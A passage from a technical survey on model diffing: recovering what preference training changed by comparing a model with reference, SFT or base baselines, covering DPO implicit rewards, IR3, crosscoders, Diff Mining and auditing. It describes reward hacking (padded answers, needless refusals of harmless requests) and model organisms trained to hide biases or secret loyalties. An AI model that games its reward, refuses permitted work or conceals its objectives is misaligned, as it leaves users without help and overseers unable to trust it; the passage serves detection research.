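The usual next step is to train the SFT model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the SFT model itself. For each prompt, training tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

Recall that the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z for each prompt, which gives:

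reward = β × log(best policy / reference) + β × log Z

To check that no other policy does better, substitute this expression for the reward in the objective. The reference cancels, which leaves:

β × log Z − β × KL(policy, best policy)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero if the policy equals the best policy and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when the two are equal.

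Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this result to skip the separate reward model. It puts the formula for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where β × log Z cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. With σ(x) standing for 1/(1 + e^−x), the loss for one pair of replies is:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of better reply − β × log-ratio of worse reply)

Both log-ratios compare the model being trained with the reference policy. Researchers call β times the log-ratio the *implicit reward* because the model never outputs it as a score, though anyone with both models' probabilities can calculate it.

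### The one baseline that returns the training reward

In the four-reply example from the background section, comparing the target with the base model made flattery look like the target's strongest goal. Suppose the developer made the target by preference-training an SFT model with β = 1 and the rewards below, and the training worked perfectly.

| Reply | Base model | SFT model | Reward | Target | Log-ratio, SFT model | Log-ratio, base model |
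|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| Long correct | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3.41 | 0.45 | +0.41 | +1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | +1.39 |
| Refusing | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.05 | −1.39 | −2.08 |

The log-ratios against the SFT model are the rewards minus 3, and they correctly show that the reward model gave flattery and a short correct answer the same reward. The log-ratios against the base model are highest for flattery. Flattery did become four times as common after pretraining, but the increase came entirely from supervised fine-tuning, not from the reward.

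For any baseline B, the general relationship is:

β × log(target / B) = reward − β × log Z + β × log(reference / B)

The last term is zero only if B is the reference policy or β is zero. With any other baseline, the inferred reward also includes the difference between that baseline and the reference policy, and more data about the target won't remove it.

How much this matters depends on how strongly training changed the model. If β had been 0.1 in the example, the same rewards would have moved the target ten times as far from the SFT model, measured in log-ratios. The long correct answer would then have ranked first even with the base model as the baseline. Flattery would still have scored above the short correct answer, because the two had equal rewards and the gap between them came only from the difference between the baselines.

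Outside observers often don't have the reference policy, because many developers of open-weight models publish the base model and the finished chat model but not the SFT model in between. Observers then have to use the base model as the baseline or use the target's own probabilities alone, which amounts to using the uniform baseline.

### When training stops short of the optimum

The inversion also assumes that training found the best policy. Zeng and colleagues point out that the derivation optimizes over all possible policies, while developers train one network on a finite number of samples and only approximately solve the problem. The log-ratio still describes how the model changed, but the changes may not match what the reward favored.

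The log-ratio can fail to reveal a high reward for a rare reply. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain reply once in a million attempts, and its reward is 5 higher than that of a typical reply. With β = 1, the best policy would produce it about 148 times in a million. But a training run that samples 100,000 replies to the prompt has only about a 10% chance of including it. Unless the network generalizes from similar replies, the log-ratio will stay near zero, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the reply's reward was no higher than a typical one's. The observer can also infer a reward that was never given, because training a network on some replies changes others. Training it to be careful about medical questions may make it careful about recipes, which the reward model might never have scored.

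With DPO, the implicit reward exists at every step of training, but it may not match the labelers' preferences. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the match on held-out pairs of replies that GPT-4 had scored. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored the better reply higher, using the implicit reward in one column and the model's own probabilities in the other.

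| β in training | Implicit reward (SFT baseline) | Own probability (uniform baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Each row describes a single model. At β = 0.1, the model appears to share GPT-4's preferences fairly well when compared with the SFT model, but appears to have no preferences at all when compared with the uniform baseline. The SFT model gave the worse reply a higher probability more often than not, perhaps because the better replies tended to be longer. A strong penalty left much of this tendency in place, but the implicit reward subtracts it. The first column is the right one for checking what the model learned in training. The second is closer to what a user would experience, because users receive the model's replies, not its log-ratios.

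### Experiments with other reference policies

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the reference policy affects the trained model's quality. They scored models on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with GPT-4's own. The Mistral model scored 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 at β = 0.1 and 16.3 at β = 0.01, but only 12.4 at β = 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, broke down completely at 0.005. Among tokens that appeared often enough to measure, the token that ends a reply fell most in probability, and it fell further as the penalty got weaker. A token-by-token comparison with the SFT model would therefore make it seem that these models' main goal is to keep writing.

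They then removed the reference policy, which they proved is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. The Mistral model's best score without a reference was 12.8, and its replies were about twice as long as with DPO. A third version scored 13.6 using the SFT model's probability for the reply *without* the prompt as the reference, so that the reward went to replies the prompt made more likely.

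The last experiment replaced the SFT model with a stronger reference. The Mistral model's best score rose to 20.3 when the reference was a better chat model built on the same Mistral base model, but fell to 15.4 when it was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from Meta. For Tulu 2, which is built on Meta's older Llama 2, the Llama reference raised the score slightly, from 10.5 with its own SFT model to 11.2, while the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.9. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model being trained to be useful.

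These models started preference training from one policy, but their reference was a different one. The model before preference training is therefore the wrong baseline for recovering the reward, although it is the obvious choice. An observer needs to know which policy the training objective used as the reference, and can't always tell that from the model's history.

Çağatan and Akgün later tested training without a reference on models that learn from their own new replies instead of a fixed dataset. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to summarize posts. At the middle size, no version with an entropy bonus did better than the SFT model, while training with the KL penalty was stable even at a higher learning rate. The smallest model could learn without a reference at a low learning rate, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus, so the bonus wasn't what kept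 it stable. They explain that the KL penalty grows as a model drifts from the reference and pulls it back, and that an entropy bonus has no such effect. They ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

This complicates the choice of baseline for models trained without a reference. In theory, the uniform baseline recovers their reward. But these models write fluent English mainly because they began as SFT models and training didn't change them enough to lose the ability. With the uniform baseline, that fluency would be counted as part of the reward. The SFT model is probably a more informative baseline here, although it has no special status in the formula.

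### Learning the reward from replies alone

Calculating a log-ratio requires both models' probabilities, which commercial chatbots rarely reveal. The method in *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) requires only samples of replies. It infers a reward, breaks the reward into features, and then looks for features that indicate *reward hacking*, which is earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

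The first stage, *contrastive inverse reinforcement learning*, works like a police lineup. For each prompt, it collects one reply from the aligned model (the one that has been through preference training) and K replies from the baseline. A network R scores all of them and tries to give the aligned model's reply the highest score. The loss is:

loss = −log [e^R(aligned reply) / (e^R(aligned reply) + sum of e^R over the K baseline replies)]

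K is 4 by default, so a network that scores all five replies equally gives the aligned one a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. With enough data, the best R is the log-ratio of the aligned model to the baseline, plus a constant for each prompt, because a reply's chance of being the aligned one is proportional to how many times more often the aligned model produces it than the baseline does. The classifier in adversarial imitation learning works on the same principle, but here the baseline stays fixed during training.

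Beigi and colleagues prove that the baseline's probabilities cancel out of this calculation, so nobody has to look them up. The inferred reward still depends on the baseline, through the replies the baseline contributes to the lineup.

To test the method, they trained models on five public reward models and checked whether R recovered each one. The introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but the detailed results give rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89, so 0.89 is the highest value. R ranked pairs of replies in the same order as the true reward 84% to 88% of the time. This percentage is easier to interpret, because a correlation that pools replies to different prompts also depends on the arbitrary constants.

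They also trained a new model on the inferred reward, starting from the baseline. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new model won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original aligned model, where 50% would mean they were equally good. In a related test, the baseline itself won only 18%. The KL divergence fell only from 0.046 for the baseline to 0.024 for the retrained model, so about half of the original difference in outputs remained, even though GPT-4 had little preference between the retrained and aligned models.

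### Finding reward hacking in the inferred reward

The second stage uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last layer of R is linear, so the reward becomes a sum:

R ≈ sum of (weight of feature × activity of feature) + constant

The third stage calculates how much each feature adds, on average, to the reward of a set of known hacked replies. It flags a feature if this contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual contribution. Without the second condition, the method would also flag features such as helpfulness that raise the reward of nearly every good reply.

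Beigi and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, a model trained on a proxy reward while a separate "gold" reward defined true quality. In the second, the model had learned to pad its answers, and in the third, to refuse harmless requests. The table compares how well the flagged features and two simpler methods separated hacked replies from normal ones. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked reply scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

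| Setting | Flagged features | Proxy reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and gold rewards | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padded answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Needless refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

In the padding setting, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like filler. Retraining provided some evidence that the flagged features drove the behavior. When the researchers penalized these features in the third setting, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

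The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hack looks like. It is better suited to learning how a known problem works than to discovering an unexpected one.

### Explaining only the change

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different reward functions can lead to the same policy. They reply that they only need a reward that faithfully explains the change in behavior and supports stable attributions to features, not the exact reward used in training. For a fixed baseline, this is mostly a good answer, because they prove that the reward is determined except for a constant added for each prompt, which can't change which of two replies scores higher.

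The attributions are less reliable than the scores. Two networks could compute the same R from different internal features, and the autoencoder would then divide that reward differently for each network. For replies that neither model produces, the scores themselves depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

The reply also limits what the method can show. The paper presents it as a way to infer the objective that a model has "actually internalized", but a reward that explains only what preference training changed leaves out whatever the model was already doing. If the examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were full of padding, for instance, the SFT model would already pad its answers. If preference training then left this unchanged, R would assign no reward to padding, even though the finished chatbot would pad everything it writes. The method works well for reward hacking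 largely because hacking tends to arise during the stage of training that the comparison covers.

The paper's ablations vary the number of baseline replies, the amount of data, the size of the reward network and the language model that supplies its features, but they never compare one aligned model with two different baselines, so they don't show how much the baseline matters. This matters here because it is unclear which baseline was used. The paper calls it the SFT model but identifies it only as Llama-2-7B, the name of a model that Meta released after pretraining alone. A pretrained model often continues a question instead of answering it. If that was the baseline for a model that had also been through supervised fine-tuning, much of R would reward simply answering the question. If preference training started directly from the pretrained model, it was the right baseline. A baseline that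 rarely answers questions could also be too far from the target for the network to estimate the ratio accurately.

### Values that come from pretraining

Comparing a chatbot with its SFT model hides every value that the two share, including any that came from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found values from pretraining in reward models. They studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and others on Meta's Llama 3. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

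The new study used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. It also used dictionaries in which psychologists had sorted words by the values they express. *Agency* words such as "success" concern individual achievement, and *communion* words such as "friends" concern relationships. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The same split appeared in the probabilities of the chat models these reward models were built from, and in those of the pretrained models the chat models were built from.

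An inherited value can mislead an observer in two ways. If the policy had the value before preference training, the log-ratio against the SFT model cancels it. If the reward model had it, training can pass it on to the policy, and the log-ratio then includes it as though the labelers had asked for it. The comparison has then recovered the training reward correctly, but that reward doesn't accurately reflect human preferences.

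More preference data reduces the problem but doesn't reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma chat model, using the same data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. On another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference, but that wasn't enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which still differed from both others. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

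These values are relative to a baseline. On average, the ten answers that Llama-based reward models scored highest included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. So Llama appears to prefer agency only when compared with Gemma, whose top ten included five communion words and no agency words. The Qwen-based reward models favored communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. Someone who used Qwen as the baseline could therefore reasonably describe Gemma as leaning toward agency.

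Christian and colleagues also applied the implicit-reward formula directly to two chat models, with Gemma as the baseline and Llama as the target. Nobody made Llama by fine-tuning Gemma, but the formula gives a reward for any such pair. Raw log-ratios turned out to be a poor guide, because the largest ones belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever use. They therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities:

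score = ½ × (p + q) × log(q / p)

Here p is the baseline's probability and q is the target's. A junk token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9, but its score is almost zero. A word that rises from 20% to 60% has a log-ratio of only 1.1 but a score of 0.44. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and those ten words received the highest scores.

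For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models of various sizes, and the gap generally grew with size. The weighting makes the comparison more useful for describing what people would notice, but it breaks the link to training, because a weighted score is not the reward even with the correct reference policy. All of this evidence comes from one-word answers, which may not predict how the models handle longer conversations, although the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens.

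Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also adds values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances models take during training after pretraining and found that, of these stages, SFT has the most influence on a model's final values. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed those values very little, because the preferred and rejected replies expressed similar values. On artificial datasets where the two kinds of reply differed sharply in values, preference training could override what the model had learned earlier. With ordinary data, then, comparing the chatbot with the SFT model may recover the training reward but reveal very little about the chatbot's values. The base model is a better baseline for finding the values that SFT added, but that comparison would also miss any values that pretraining had already produced.

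## One fine-tuned model compared with its chat version and its base version

A direct way to test how much the baseline matters is to keep the target model fixed and change the baseline. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this with chat models that had received extra training on one narrow subject, comparing each target with the chat model it came from and then with that chat model's base model. An AI investigator identified the narrow subject about equally well with either baseline, so the apparent goal hardly changed. In most of the earlier examples, changing the baseline did change the apparent goal, and the difference probably comes from how narrow the extra training was here.

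### Turning a difference into words

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Minder and colleagues look for the effects of training by subtracting one model's activations from another's. This is a form of *model diffing*, which means finding and describing the differences between two models, from their outputs or their internals. Their method, the *Activation Difference Lens*, works as follows:

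1. Run the target and the baseline on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the target's extra training.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the baseline's activations from the target's for each of the first five tokens, and average the results over all the passages.
3. Translate the average difference into words. The main technique gives the target a prompt in which several words each appear twice, joined by an arrow, and replaces the activations of the last token with the difference. The model then tends to continue with a word that the difference represents.
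4. *Steer* the target by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it answers unrelated requests, and look at what it writes.

The differences are often easy to interpret, even though the passages are unrelated to the training. One target, a copy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had acquired a preference for cats although its extra training data contained only sequences of numbers. Its difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cozy cat coffee. A target with extra training on risky financial advice answered the same request by suggesting that the reader triple the risk.

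### Results on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual behavior. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, for instance that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had in fact rejected. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which made them behave badly on other subjects too. Six played a guessing game in which they had to avoid saying a secret word, and one was the cat lover.

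An investigator based on OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to work out what each model's extra training had been about. It received the translated words and some steered replies, and could send a few prompts to both the target and the baseline. Another version got no information from inside the models but could send up to 50 prompts. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the investigator had found the broad objective.

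| Investigator | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Prompts only, up to 50 | 39% | 1% |

Both investigators could question the baseline, so the advantage came from looking inside the models, not from having a baseline to compare them with. The abstract's claim that the lens is over 30 times better at identifying specific details depends on the 1% figure. That figure can't be a share of 33 models, since one model would be 3%. If it is a share of the individual runs, it means only one or two successes. The advantage in finding the broad objective is better supported. With a weaker version of GPT-5 as the investigator, the lens raised the success rate from 12% to 97%, though in a single run.

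### Replacing the chat model with the base model

In these tests the baseline was the chat model that each target came from. For the swap, Minder and colleagues used five false facts and two chat models, Qwen3 1.7B and one from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, and made the base model the baseline instead. The difference then includes everything that chat training changed as well as everything the narrow training changed:

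target − base model = (target − chat model) + (chat model − base model)

As with log-ratios, the last term depends only on the two baselines.

The trace of the narrow training was weaker when the fine-tuned model was compared with its base version instead of its chat version. Fewer of the translated words were relevant to the false fact, and steered replies resembled the training documents less. But the trace was still clearly visible, and the investigator's grades did not differ significantly between the two baselines. Minder and colleagues conclude that the most recent narrow training dominates the difference, even when the difference also includes all of chat training. They connect this to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite what they learned earlier.

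The log-ratio formula suggests a simpler reason why the apparent goal stayed the same. Changing the baseline changes the log-ratio only for behaviors on which the two baselines differ, and presumably neither the chat model nor the base model had learned the false facts. Suppose the target recommends baking cakes at 450 degrees in 60% of its answers about cakes, and both baselines do so in 1%. The log-ratio is 4.1 with either baseline. Suppose also that the target and the chat model open 60% of their replies with a friendly remark, while the base model does so in only 5%. Switching from the chat model to the base model as the baseline raises the log-ratio for friendliness from 0 to 2.5. Friendliness then becomes part of the explanation but still ranks below the cake advice.

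The investigator's grades would probably not reveal a change of this kind. The grader looked for the planted fact, so an investigator that also noticed signs of chat training could leave them out without getting a lower grade. Ten targets are also too few for a small difference in grades to be statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that a strong planted trait can still be detected when the baseline changes, but not that the two baselines give the same overall picture of the model.

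### Why ordinary training may give a different result

Minder and colleagues also examined the last term of the sum by itself, comparing the base and chat versions of three models with no narrow training. They found little or nothing with the lens, except at one token position in Qwen3 1.7B. The difference there translated into seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", and it isn't clear whether these relate to chat training. The researchers didn't have the companies' training data, so they judged relevance using a public dataset and a general description of chat training. This makes a negative result less certain here than for a model organism.

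Using the base model as the baseline added a term that the lens can barely read, so the planted fact had little competition. This helps explain the result of switching baselines. If the target's interesting behavior had come from broad training, the lens might have found nothing with either baseline, and the two would have agreed only because both comparisons had failed.

Narrow training probably leaves such a strong trace because all its documents share a subject. A model trained on 40,000 documents about cakes can predict them slightly better by favoring cakes in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this on three models by replacing the part of the target's activations that lay along the trace with the corresponding part of the baseline's. The targets then predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, which suggests that the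 trace is a kind of overfitting. A trace of cakes in unrelated text is therefore good evidence of what the model was trained on, but weak evidence that it is trying to bring up cakes.

Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact reduced it a lot, and with equal numbers the investigator could no longer reliably find even the broad objective. Some models, particularly the Llama model, also learned the false fact less well, so part of the reduction came from weaker learning. But in the models trained on bad advice, mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the trace while most of the bad behavior remained, so the strength of the trace is a poor measure of the strength of the behavior.

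Training on a moderately broad subject fell in between. Minder and colleagues examined three image-reading models that other researchers had adapted to medicine, food or satellite images. The traces were faint, but an investigator that used them without sending any prompts still did clearly better than one that sent 50 prompts. The investigator using the traces did worse when allowed five prompts, because it got sidetracked describing imaginary pictures to the models.

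### Crosscoders find more between base and chat models

The lens averages over many passages, so it can miss a feature that matters only when a user says something specific. Researchers can look for such features one at a time with *crosscoders*, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Beigi and colleagues used to break a reward into features. It learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature is active to the same degree in both, but has a separate vector for reconstructing each model's activations. If the base model's vector has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

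Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. It produced thousands of features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them made no sense to the researchers. They checked how exclusive the features were by finding the multiple of each feature that best reconstructed each model's activations, and taking the ratio:

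ν = best multiple for the base model / best multiple for the chat model

ν should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model uses and near 1 for a feature that both models use equally. Most of the supposedly exclusive features were present in both models, at different strengths.

Mistakes of this kind exaggerate the difference between target and baseline. If the base model uses a concept 80% as strongly as the chat model does, the natural logarithm of the chat-to-base ratio is only 0.22. But if the crosscoder sets the base model's vector to zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and an observer may conclude that chat training created a concern that was already present in the base model.

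### How shared features came to look exclusive

Dumas and colleagues traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. The usual *L1 penalty* charges for each feature according to its strength:

penalty = activation × (length of base vector + length of chat vector)

The penalty causes two kinds of error. If a concept matters slightly more in the chat model, removing the base model's vector may lower the penalty enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. Dumas and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*. In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose the concept has an activation of 3 and a vector of length 1 in each model. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for one shared feature and (3 × 1) + (3 × 1) = 6 for two exclusive features, so splitting the concept does not increase the penalty.

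The remedy is to limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) formally describes a method for this called BatchTopK, which ranks all the features active in a batch of text by the same product and keeps only the highest, an average of k per token. Splitting a concept into two features now takes up two places instead of one, and each feature ranks lower than a single feature for the whole concept would.

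With this change the spurious features disappeared, and the crosscoder found more features that really were specific to the chat model. One was active when the user made a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Others responded to questions about the model's own feelings, requests for harmful instructions, or stereotypes. When the researchers activated some of these features, the chat model refused to explain how to make cheese. Compared with its base model, this chat model appears concerned with refusing harmful requests, noticing users' mistakes and handling questions about itself.

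Even the corrected crosscoder favors shared features, because a shared feature takes up one place in the dictionary but helps reconstruct both models. A feature unique to one model has to be unusually important to be included, so the crosscoder may miss subtle differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

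Dumas and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. To compare the methods, they fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the difference that each method had reconstructed, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap, but the part it had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. The autoencoder trained on differences closed 88%, and its leftover error closed only 30%. So a description of how the chat model differs from its base depends on the method as well as on the baseline. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that comparing outputs alone can do about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

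Crosscoders show a different set of concerns when the baseline is already a chat model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a copy that had received further preference training with SimPO. Features for following instructions increased by 151.7%, those for using several languages by 43.8% and those for safety by 32.8%. Features in which the model refers to itself fell by 44.1%, and those for managing hallucinations fell by 68.5%. This comparison alone might suggest that the new model cares little about describing itself correctly. Compared with a base model, it might still appear much more concerned with its own identity. This is only a guess, because Boughorbel and colleagues did not make that comparison and their models are larger than the ones Dumas and colleagues studied.

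### Comparing the next word

*Diff Mining* needs no access to activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, or *logits*, that two models give to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

Δ(token, context) = target's logit − baseline's logit

Within one context, this equals the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token. It ranks tokens in the same order as the implicit reward, but it scores one token at a time instead of a whole reply.

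The method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 passages. In each context, it lists the K tokens whose logits rose most, with K usually set to 100. The score of a token is how often it makes the list:

score(token) = share of contexts in which the token is among the K largest increases

A vocabulary typically has 100,000 tokens or more, so a token chosen at random would make the list in at most 0.1% of contexts. When Christian and colleagues used raw log-ratios, junk tokens came out on top. Counting appearances helps because a junk token with a huge log-ratio in one context scores well only if it also rises in many others, though some junk tokens still do.

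Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on diluted training, where the Activation Difference Lens had struggled. Their targets were copies of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned false facts about baking from documents mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text, from none to twice the amount of baking text. At every level of dilution, Diff Mining found significantly more relevant tokens than the lens, and an investigator given those tokens got better grades. The test used only one family of targets. It also used a version of the lens that translates differences into words in a simpler way, which Minder and colleagues had found less effective than their main one, so Diff Mining's advantage over the full lens may be smaller.

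Diff Mining can also separate several effects of training. Kocher and colleagues took a model that had learned false facts about baking and computer code, and grouped the tokens that tended to rise in the same contexts. One group was mostly about professional baking and another mostly about code. An observer who saw a single combined list might have looked for one goal that explained both topics.

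Another target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The tokens that rose most included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Compared with Llama, the target's most noticeable tendency is to hesitate. That tendency would probably not stand out in a comparison with R1, which presumably hesitates in the same way.

### Fifty-two hidden biases

A harder test used an open copy of a model that Anthropic had designed for an auditing exercise. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about how reward models score responses, for example that they give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Further training then taught it to hide these biases. In the original exercise, not every team of auditors uncovered the hidden objective, even after tens of hours.

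On ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "AI" ranked first, which fits the common theme of the false beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, matched a belief that reward models dislike a certain feature in Kotlin code. "Chocolate" matched the recipes, and "aluminum", "iron" and "atomic" matched a belief that replies mentioning a chemical element should give its atomic number.

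A third is a generous estimate of what an auditor would learn, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases to match tokens against. With 52 biases on so many subjects, some matches are likely by chance. Further down the ranking, "Hindi" and "population" each scored 7.7%, the same as the word "for". The tokens also don't show what the model is trying to do. Someone who sees "Kotlin" can't tell whether the model favors the language, avoids it or writes it in an odd way. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first step for finding things to investigate, and the results support that use.

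### The text is a second choice

Kocher and colleagues then changed only the text on which they compared the target and the baseline, using web pages, a collection of reasoning in several languages, and a set of school math problems. For each token, the table gives the share of contexts in which its highest-scoring spelling was among the largest increases.

| Token | Web pages | Several languages | Math problems |
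|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | under 5% | 6.3% |
| chocolate | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| color | under 7% | 16.8% | under 7% |
| odds | under 7% | under 5% | 14.5% |

"Color" ranked first on the multilingual text but wasn't among the leading tokens on the web pages. The token matches a belief that reward models prefer Spanish replies to contain a color word. "Odds" stood out only on the math problems, and it matches a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only web pages would probably have missed both.

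This happens because a log-ratio describes one situation, and any summary of a model has to average over many. Suppose a bias gives color words a log-ratio of 2 in Spanish and 0 in English. With the same target and baseline, the average is 0 if all the text is English, 1 if half of it is Spanish, and 2 if all of it is Spanish. An explanation such as "compared with its chat version, this model cares about chocolate" is therefore incomplete unless it includes which text was used.

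Kocher and colleagues suggest using varied text, or text on a particular topic if the auditor already suspects something. Neither removes the difficulty, because varied text dilutes a bias that appears only in rare situations, and choosing a topic requires some idea of what to look for.

The baseline can also limit which text the comparison can use. Chat models are trained on special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but a base model has had little or no training on them. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper* reports that Gemma 2's official chat format often breaks the base model. The replication therefore used plain-text labels for the two speakers, while acknowledging that some of the chat model's features may respond mainly to the special markers. Dumas and colleagues found that these markers play an important part in what chat training changes,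 so text that suits the base model may hide some of the differences the comparison is meant to find. If the chat version is the baseline, both models can process the official format.

### Exaggerating the difference

Diff Mining only reads the difference between two models' logits. *Logit-difference amplification*, which Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath introduced in 2025, uses the difference to generate text:

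amplified logit = target's logit + α × (target's logit − baseline's logit)

Amplification multiplies the target's probability for each token by the ratio of target to baseline, raised to the power α, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a harmful reply begins with a token that the baseline produces once in a million attempts and the target once in 10,000. With α = 1, the amplified model produces it about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough for an auditor to notice. With a baseline that also produces the token once in 10,000 attempts, amplification has no effect on it. The method therefore brings out rare behavior only if the target does it more often than the baseline.

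Kocher and colleagues point out that the right α can be hard to find. If the target produces a token once in ten million attempts and the baseline once in a billion, setting α to 1 raises the rate to about one in 100,000, which is still too rare to find by sampling. A larger α would raise it further, but the text may become incoherent before the behavior appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never has to produce the token.

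### A safety prompt as the baseline

All these methods need an earlier version of the target, which outsiders often can't get. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper, tries using a model given a safety prompt as the baseline instead. Its method, *adversarial decoding*, also amplifies the difference between two sets of logits to expose tokens that the target would almost never produce in normal use.

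The test used *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each of which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't admit to these behaviors when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

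The same pattern appears in the workshop paper with a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the target's and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each set of weights. This method was much better than earlier methods on the models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly better than the simplest comparison methods on those trained on demonstrations. Adversarial decoding performed about as well, and it still worked with the safety-prompted baseline when the original model was unavailable.

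Changing the prompt doesn't undo any training, so a comparison with this baseline measures something different. A hypothetical example shows what can happen when the target itself receives the safety prompt.

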